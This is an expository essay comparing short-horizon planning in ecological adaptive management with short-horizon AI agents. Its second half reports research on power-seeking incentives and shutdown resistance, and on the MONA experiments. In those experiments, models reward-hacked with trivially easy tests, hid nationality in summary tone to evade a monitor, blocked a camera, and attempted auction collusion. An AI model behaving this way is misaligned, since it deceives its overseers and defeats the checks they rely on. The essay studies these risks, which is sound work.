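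Walters reports that populations of fish and other vertebrates seldom respond fully to an experiment in less than a decade or two, so experiments seldom look worthwhile at the discount rates of 3 percent or more that planners usually apply. He argues that people already make sacrifices today to preserve forests and parks for later generations, and that they have as much reason to leave those generations better information.

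### Duck hunting in North America

The longest-running example that Westgate and colleagues list is the regulation of duck hunting in the United States. *Adaptive Harvest Management* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2024) describes the yearly cycle the government has used since 1995. Officials choose restrictive, moderate or liberal hunting rules, or a closed season, for each of four migration routes. They predict the next year's duck population with several models, compare the predictions with surveys, and give more weight to the models that predicted well. For the main mallard populations, they now also re-estimate survival and breeding rates every year.

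Each decision lasts one season, but for most mallards the agency aims to maximize the total harvest over the long run. It therefore can't let hunters wipe out the ducks for one good year. This combines a short commitment with a long objective, as re-planning is supposed to.

One of the main uncertainties is whether hunting adds to other causes of death or whether fewer ducks die naturally when hunters kill more. Keeping the same hunting rules every year does little to settle this. Suppose hunters kill 11 percent of mallards each year. One model predicts that 70 percent would survive without hunting and that hunting reduces this by 11 percent, to 62.3 percent. The other predicts that 62.3 percent survive either way. As long as the hunting rate stays at 11 percent, the models make identical predictions, and more data will not show which is right.

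Giving up one hunting season would make the two models' predictions differ by about 540,000 ducks. The 2024 survey of mid-continent mallards had a standard error of 250,000. With that error, and if breeding were perfectly predictable, a count that exactly matched the first model's prediction would raise that model's probability from 50 to 91 percent.

In practice, duck hunting rules have hardly changed. A waterfowl coordinator at the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission says liberal 60-day seasons have been in place since 1995, through both high and low duck numbers. In 2003, at the request of regional councils, officials ruled out closed seasons as long as mid-continent mallards stayed above a set number. They judged that closures above that level were unnecessary for a sustainable harvest. However, a closed season would have been the most informative experiment. The data still contain some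 contrast, because hunting rates vary under the same rules and stricter rules applied from 1988 to 1993.

Recent mallard counts make this uncertainty more important. The Service estimated 6.61 million mid-continent mallards in 2024, near the bottom of the range since 1992. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports that the 2026 survey found the fewest mallards in 33 years, although the total number of ducks was steady at 33.4 million. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, scientists blame drought and wetland loss and note that the harvest is still sustainable according to the models. They may well be right, but three decades of more varied rules would have provided a stronger test.

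### Floods from Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam holds back the Colorado River just upstream of the Grand Canyon. It traps sand and has nearly ended the natural spring floods, so beaches have shrunk and new plants have grown along the banks. In 1996 the dam's managers released a week-long artificial flood to see whether it would rebuild the beaches.

Within days, the flood had built new beaches, but many of them eroded over the following months. Scientists found that much of the sand had come from other sandbars, not from the riverbed as they had expected. Managers therefore timed many later floods to follow storms that had washed new sand into the river. Each flood committed the managers for only a short time, so they could correct the error in the model that the first one exposed.

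Other effects took longer to understand. Young rainbow trout survived unusually well after a flood in March 2008, although Walters had warned that spring floods might harm the trout fishery below the dam. The higher survival was good for anglers but a concern for the humpback chub, an endangered native fish, because trout compete with chub and eat their young. A manager who monitored only the beaches would have missed this effect.

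Westgate and colleagues explain that scientists at Glen Canyon Dam write down several models of the river and check which one best explains the changes after each release of water. The scientists use this method because they have no identical canyon to leave unflooded for comparison.

### Fish stocks

Heavy fishing had greatly reduced the sockeye salmon on the Fraser River in British Columbia. In 1976 Walters and Ray Hilborn proposed fishing less for a time to test whether the stocks would rebuild and become more productive. Government biologists suggested a cheaper pilot study that would change the number of spawning fish at only one or a few sites.

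Walters and Hilborn objected that the pilot could miss the most important effect, the return of salmon to the many spawning sites they had abandoned. The fish might return only once the whole population was large enough for some to spread. Walters and Hilborn were thinking of the river's pink salmon, which a landslide had nearly eliminated from the upper river early in the twentieth century. In the early 1950s, a few thousand appeared in one upriver tributary. By the late 1980s, several million were returning. Researchers who studied a single site for only a few years would have treated those first arrivals as unimportant.

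Small experiments are not always the cautious choice, but large ones can be dangerous. Scientists have long disagreed about whether fishing or the environment causes the Pacific halibut stock to rise and fall. Continuing to fish hard while the stock declines would settle the question, but Walters agrees that this would be too costly and risky.

### How often managers complete the cycle

Walters took part in 25 planning exercises for adaptive management of rivers and coasts over 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners couldn't find a practical experiment. The rest disappeared without a result or got stuck refining their models.

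Ten years later, *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters, 2007) counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had failed in the sense that no experiment took place. Walters attributed these failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead the work.

Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature and found the same pattern:

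| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles on adaptive management in relevant fields | 1,336 |
| Articles that gave it a prominent place | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that also compared results with an explicit model | 13 |

Only three of the 13 projects had listed durations of more than ten years. None was a fisheries project. The search could have missed work that managers never published, and 58 articles described projects that were just starting, some of which may have succeeded since.

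A legal requirement to manage adaptively doesn't guarantee that anyone collects the evidence needed to do it. California law required an adaptive approach to the state's marine reserves, but Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, found little interest in the monitoring that would show which reserves were working.

These counts show how seldom agencies carry out adaptive management, not that it fails when they do. Short horizons are part of the reason. Walters points out that decisive action causes immediate problems, such as protests and the risk of embarrassment, while the harm from delay comes later. Even a short delay may leave the decision to someone else. An official with a short career horizon can thus have good reason to avoid an experiment that would benefit the public in the long run.

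### When a small step can't be undone

Small steps protect against error only if the agency can still change course when it discovers the error. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that even a risk-neutral planner has an extra reason to delay an irreversible decision if they may learn more later.

Suppose a town could flood a valley for a reservoir now or in ten years. The valley is equally likely to be ordinary or valuable, and the town will learn which within ten years. If it is ordinary, the reservoir brings a net benefit of 5 in the first ten years and 25 after that. If it is valuable, flooding it causes a net loss of 4 in the first ten years and 16 after that.

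| Choice | If the valley is ordinary | If it is valuable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood now, permanently | 30 | −20 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Flood now, with the option of full restoration at no cost | 30 | −4 | 13 |

A planner who assumed the town would learn nothing would value flooding the valley in ten years at 4.5, and so would flood it now. If the town does learn, waiting is worth 12.5. The difference of 8 is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. If the town can restore the valley completely, this value disappears and flooding now is slightly better than waiting.

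The size of a policy change is a poor guide to its safety. A small decision can be permanent, as when a town drains the last pond where a rare frog lives, while a large change in tax rates may last only until the next budget.

Walters recommends looking for a reversible action that can replace an irreversible one. Nuclear power plants on the Hudson River killed fish larvae by drawing them in with cooling water, and environmental groups demanded cooling towers that could cost up to $1 billion. Scientists disputed whether the larval deaths reduced the number of adult fish. The plants could instead have shut down for refuelling at the same time every second year, so that scientists could compare years with many and few larval deaths. That would have cost several million dollars a year, whereas even a 10 percent chance of having to build the towers amounts to an expected cost of up to $100 million.

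### Evidence without a control group

None of these histories compares an agency that plans in short steps with a similar agency that makes long plans, so we can't use them to measure how much short commitments improve results. They can show what is possible, though. The Glen Canyon floods show that a brief experiment can correct a mistaken model, and the pink salmon case shows that a small early change can have a very large effect decades later.

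Working out what caused an outcome is harder when several things changed at once. Sea lampreys, which prey on other fish, and heavy fishing both increased sharply in the Great Lakes at about the same time, and lake trout collapsed. Models that attribute the collapse to either one can fit the same records but imply different policies. Walters warns that adding detail to such models won't resolve this difference. He also notes that a control group is only a way to predict what would have happened without the treatment, and that a good model or a record from before the change can sometimes serve the same purpose.

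The timing of a failure can rule out some explanations for it. When sturgeon stopped reproducing successfully below Libby Dam, people suspected the loss of backwater habitat, a fall in nutrients or weaker summer flows. Walters and Josh Korman calculated when each cause would have taken effect. Habitat loss would have caused the failure many years too early and the fall in nutrients several years too late, so only the weaker flows fitted the record. Ruling out the other two causes could save the cost of restoring habitat or adding nutrients to help the sturgeon.

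An agency can also vary a policy deliberately when past records contain no such variation. On the Columbia River, dam operators released more water each spring to help young salmon reach the sea, which cost over $40 million a year in lost electricity. Ocean conditions, hatcheries and habitat were changing at the same time, so nobody could isolate the effect of the extra water. Walters suggested alternating high and normal flows from year to year, which would have cost less than high flows every year and made the effect easier to detect.

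## Arguments and tests on whether short-horizon agents are safer

Even an agent with a perfect world model can do harm if its goal leaves out something people care about. Some AI safety researchers therefore see a short horizon as protection against a bad goal as well as a bad model. An agent that doesn't look far ahead has less to gain from gathering resources or resisting shutdown, but it also has less reason to avoid damage that builds up slowly.

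### How soon power pays off

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step from its ordinary work. It could instead spend 20 steps taking over more computers, earning nothing, and then earn 2 per step forever. If the agent's discount factor is γ, the takeover is worth 2γ²⁰ times as much as ordinary work. That is 1.64 times as much at γ = 0.99, but only 0.24 times as much at γ = 0.9. The agent gains from the takeover only if γ is above about 0.966.

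A lower discount factor weakens this incentive but does not remove it. If the takeover needed 5 steps instead of 20, it would be worth 1.18 times as much as ordinary work even at a discount factor of 0.9. A faster agent may therefore need a lower discount factor than a slow one.

Resisting shutdown can benefit an agent even sooner. If operators are about to switch off an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step, staying on is worth γ/(1 − γ) to it, where γ is its discount factor. This is 99 when γ is 0.99, 9 when γ is 0.9, 1 when γ is 0.5, and zero only when γ is zero.

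In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They doubt that safety tests would reveal the danger, because such an agent could behave well during a test to get what it wants later. The benefit of that strategy is delayed, so a myopic agent would have no reason to adopt it.

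### What the theorems on power prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state as the average value that an agent could obtain from it across many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function and V*_R is the best return available under it. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

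Suppose one action leads to a copy of every option that another action offers, plus some extra ones. If a reward function favours the action with fewer options, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a reward function that favours the action with more. So at every discount factor, keeping more options open is at least as good for half or more of the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

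How strong the tendency is can still depend on the discount factor. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on. If it stays on, it spends one step in a given state and can then settle in whichever of k states it likes best, including that one. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, staying on is better for a share of reward functions equal to

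$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\gamma\,\frac{k}{k+1}$$

| Discount factor | 2 states to choose from | 10 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 87% | 94% |
| Close to 1 | 67% | 91% | 99% |

A very low discount factor nearly removes the tendency in this example, but a discount factor of 0.9 leaves most of it because the extra options are only one step away.

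Turner and colleagues' general theorem on shutdown covers only agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Such agents tend not to end up in any one state if they can reach others, and shutdown is a single state with no exit. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, favour moving away from a ghost. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a discount factor near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

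The theorems also assume a finite number of states, an agent that can observe its state fully, and an optimal policy, which trained agents rarely have. The proofs count every assignment of rewards to states equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. The result that holds at every discount factor requires an exact copy of one set of options inside another, a condition that few environments meet. Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI system would seek power.

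### Harm through neglect

An agent can do a lot of damage without planning to gain power. Suppose an agent controls a farm's irrigation and tries to maximise the harvest. Using slightly salty water increases this year's harvest but leaves salt in the soil, and the crops fail after ten years. An agent with a short horizon keeps using the water even if its model correctly predicts the failure, because it gives little or no weight to harvests that far ahead. A planner with a low discount factor always chose Take for the same reason.

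An agent with a long horizon would protect the soil, because it needs the soil for later harvests. But it might also spend years buying up the valley's water rights, leaving the neighbouring farms dry. The table compares this harm with damage to the soil.

| Type of harm | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a long plan (buying up the valley's water) | Little incentive, because the payoff comes too late | Strong incentive if the plan would raise later harvests enough |
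| Arises as a delayed side effect (salt in the soil) | The agent ignores the harm, even if its goal covers it | The agent avoids the harm if its model predicts it and its goal covers it |

A longer horizon protects people from side effects only when those effects also set back the agent's own goal. If the salt ended up in a neighbour's well instead, it would not affect the farm's harvest, and neither agent would have a reason to stop.

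A penalty for unfamiliar actions doesn't reliably stop an agent from neglecting delayed consequences. In Nidadala and Guthi's example, greedy actions lead to a penalty later, but the recorded data consist mostly of greedy actions. Patient actions are therefore unfamiliar, and penalizing them could make the agent even greedier.

### Moving foresight to an overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, meant to remove the incentive for harmful long plans without making the agent useless at long tasks. The agent learns to do well on one step at a time, while an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later. The overseer can be a person, a group of forecasters or another AI model.

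The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two actions that produce a high reward only in combination. For example, a student might talk a teacher into setting an easy exam and then get full marks on it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high total reward over the whole task. MONA favours the action that maximises

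$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. If the student learned this way, the high mark would not reinforce the earlier conversation with the teacher.

If r^A equals the true optimal value of the next state, the agent loses nothing by using a short horizon, as in the method by Cheng and colleagues. If r^A equals the value of letting an expert take over after the current action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it can always choose the expert's action or a better one.

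The agent's foresight therefore depends on the overseer's model of the future. If the overseer of the irrigation agent doesn't know about salt build-up, the agent will ruin the soil just as it would without an overseer. If the overseer overestimates the value of some action, the agent will learn to take that action.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, when the agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the current state and the current rewards, including the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent may therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

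### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each environment, both methods used the same rewards but differed in whether rewards from later steps could influence earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It received a reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. For example, if a program is supposed to check whether a triangle has two equal sides, and the correct answer in every test is "true", a program that always answers "true" will pass. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was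 lower and the programs were better. The researchers ran each method ten times. They told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the results may not carry over to a model in normal use.

In the second environment, the same model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

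With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly without mentioning nationality, because it learned to convey nationality covertly through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary presented this as a sign of low debt when the applicant was Welsh, but stressed how little money was left over when an otherwise identical applicant was English. Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced the model's accuracy, confirming that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the model scored about 70 percent, and changing the nationality made no difference.

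The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid discussing nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The one-step agent pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera.

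Farquhar and colleagues also used this environment to vary the horizon and the quality of the overseer's judgment. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack. But they had calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, whereas a real overseer would have to work out what the right behavior was.

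When an agent trained this way optimises over several steps, the overseer's approval stands in for the value of everything after the last step. This removes the agent's incentive to pursue any later payoff, however large, but also its incentive to avoid a later disaster that the overseer has missed.

The researchers also built an environment, left out of the main results, in which two agents competed in a series of auctions. Over the whole series, the agents could have earned more by colluding, taking turns to win at very low prices. Agents with ordinary training tried this and found several ways to signal to each other, but neither they nor the MONA agents learned to do it consistently.

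### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually get less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, because it doesn't try to maximise total reward. This is an advantage if the reward is a poor measure of what people want, as it was for the easy tests. If the reward is accurate, the agent misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

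In January 2025, MONA's designers advised developers to monitor existing systems for reward hacking and correct it. They did not recommend MONA for those systems, but advised studying it for later ones whose strategies people may not be able to evaluate.

An overseer could judge actions better by observing their results, but this can bring the hacks back. In one version of the loan test, approval came from a frozen copy of the model, and this copy read the summary and made the loan decision. The agent again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because the tone influenced the frozen copy. The overseer has to base approval on whether an action seems good in advance. If it instead waits for the real outcome and rewards the action accordingly, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

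### Objections and a partial replication

In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discuss an objection that draws on Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training*. Training one step at a time doesn't reward long-term schemes, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained agent has no long-term goals. A language model might acquire such goals in some other way, reason about them while choosing its next action, and pick one that commits its later selves to a scheme. The three think this is a reasonable concern but not an inevitable outcome. The objection applies to any claim that myopic training makes an agent myopic.

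*Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, 2021) raises the related problem that an agent may reason as if its choice were linked to those of its copies at other times. Suppose that at each step an agent can pay 1 to give the agent at the next step 10. An agent that cares only about the current step should never pay. But if it reasons that its predecessor decides exactly as it does, it may compare a world where every copy pays and each nets 9 with one where none pays and each gets 0. It would then pay, even though its goal covers only the current step.

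MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The final version of the reward discouraged this by penalising long programs. A designer can make each step smaller to limit the harm it can do, but nobody knows how small a step would have to be for a system far more capable than people.

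One reader of the blog post worried that an agent trained this way would learn to please its judges instead of getting things done. The reply was that such an agent might be inefficient but not useless. If an overseer wrongly approves of clicking on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, the overseer can approve of going back at the next step. This works for mistakes that the agent can undo and the overseer will soon notice, but not for salt in the soil, which the agent can't undo and the overseer won't soon notice.

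*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the weakest part of the Camera Dropbox test, an overseer that was given the correct answer. Heath first checked the original result using the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for a neural network agent. He then replaced the perfect overseer with one trained on examples. The new overseer scored each action by estimating the probability that it belonged to the intended behavior and subtracting the probability that it belonged to the hack.

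| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer (original data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer (new run) | 0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent never hacked, but it rarely completed the task. Heath attributes the low completion rate mainly to too little training. His runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. With so little training, the agent may not have had a chance to discover the hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath worked alone and did not retrain the agents in the first two rows, so the main result still lacks an independent replication.

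### Short plans that protect future options

A designer could also keep the agent's plan short but have it value what people might want later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that doesn't yet know its true goal. At each step there is a probability p that a person reveals the goal, and the agent pursues it from then on. Until that happens, the agent does best by planning with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ and the reward

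$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s,\gamma)]$$

The first term is the current state's reward, averaged over all the goals the agent might have. The second is the average value of starting from that state once the agent knows its goal, calculated with the full discount factor γ.

If p is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.891, which shortens its effective horizon from 100 steps to about 9. Suppose it can keep a field in either of two states. One yields 1 per step but spoils the field for most other uses, so the second average is 40. The other yields 0.8 per step, and its second average is 60. R′ is 4.9 for the spoiled state and 6.72 for the other, so the agent preserves the field. A planner that used the lower discount factor without the second term would spoil the field for the extra 0.2 per step.

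Turner and colleagues tested an existing method with a similar aim in two small grid worlds. The method penalises an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve 20 randomly chosen goals, compared with doing nothing. In one world, the agent could take a shortcut by irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, and in the other it could bump into a person on the way to its target. The researchers scored each agent as if it learned its true goal after ten steps.

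In the crate world, the penalised agent scored higher than an ordinary one on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In the other world, it scored higher on only 493, no better than chance. When the true goal included a penalty for the side effect, the penalised agent scored far higher in both worlds. People care about being bumped into, but bumping into them doesn't limit what the agent can do later, so random goals are a poor test for that kind of harm.

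These experiments used a discount factor of 0.996, so they tested the concern for future options but not its combination with a short plan.

Making an agent care about future options can also bring back the original danger. An agent that values its own ability to achieve many goals is seeking power in the sense of the earlier theorems, and Turner and colleagues warn that it might prevent people from correcting it. The penalty they tested is meant to avoid this by applying to gains in ability as well as losses. Like MONA, it relies on knowledge of what will matter later, because someone has to estimate how each action affects those future goals.

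### The comparison that is missing

The MONA experiments vary the horizon while holding the rewards fixed, so they are good evidence that a longer horizon can cause reward hacking. They don't measure whether the one-step agents neglected delayed side effects more often. A fuller test would train the same model at several horizons, with the same tools and tasks, and count both reward hacking and neglected delayed side effects.

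Accidents with AI agents that work for hours or days can't replace such a test because, as with METR's time horizons, how long an agent works doesn't show how far ahead it plans. If a long-running agent breaks into a computer system, it may have followed a long plan, or it may have taken a series of steps that each looked useful at the time. To find out whether a shorter horizon would have prevented the break-in, investigators would need to run a short-horizon version of the same agent in the same situation, and no such comparison exists.
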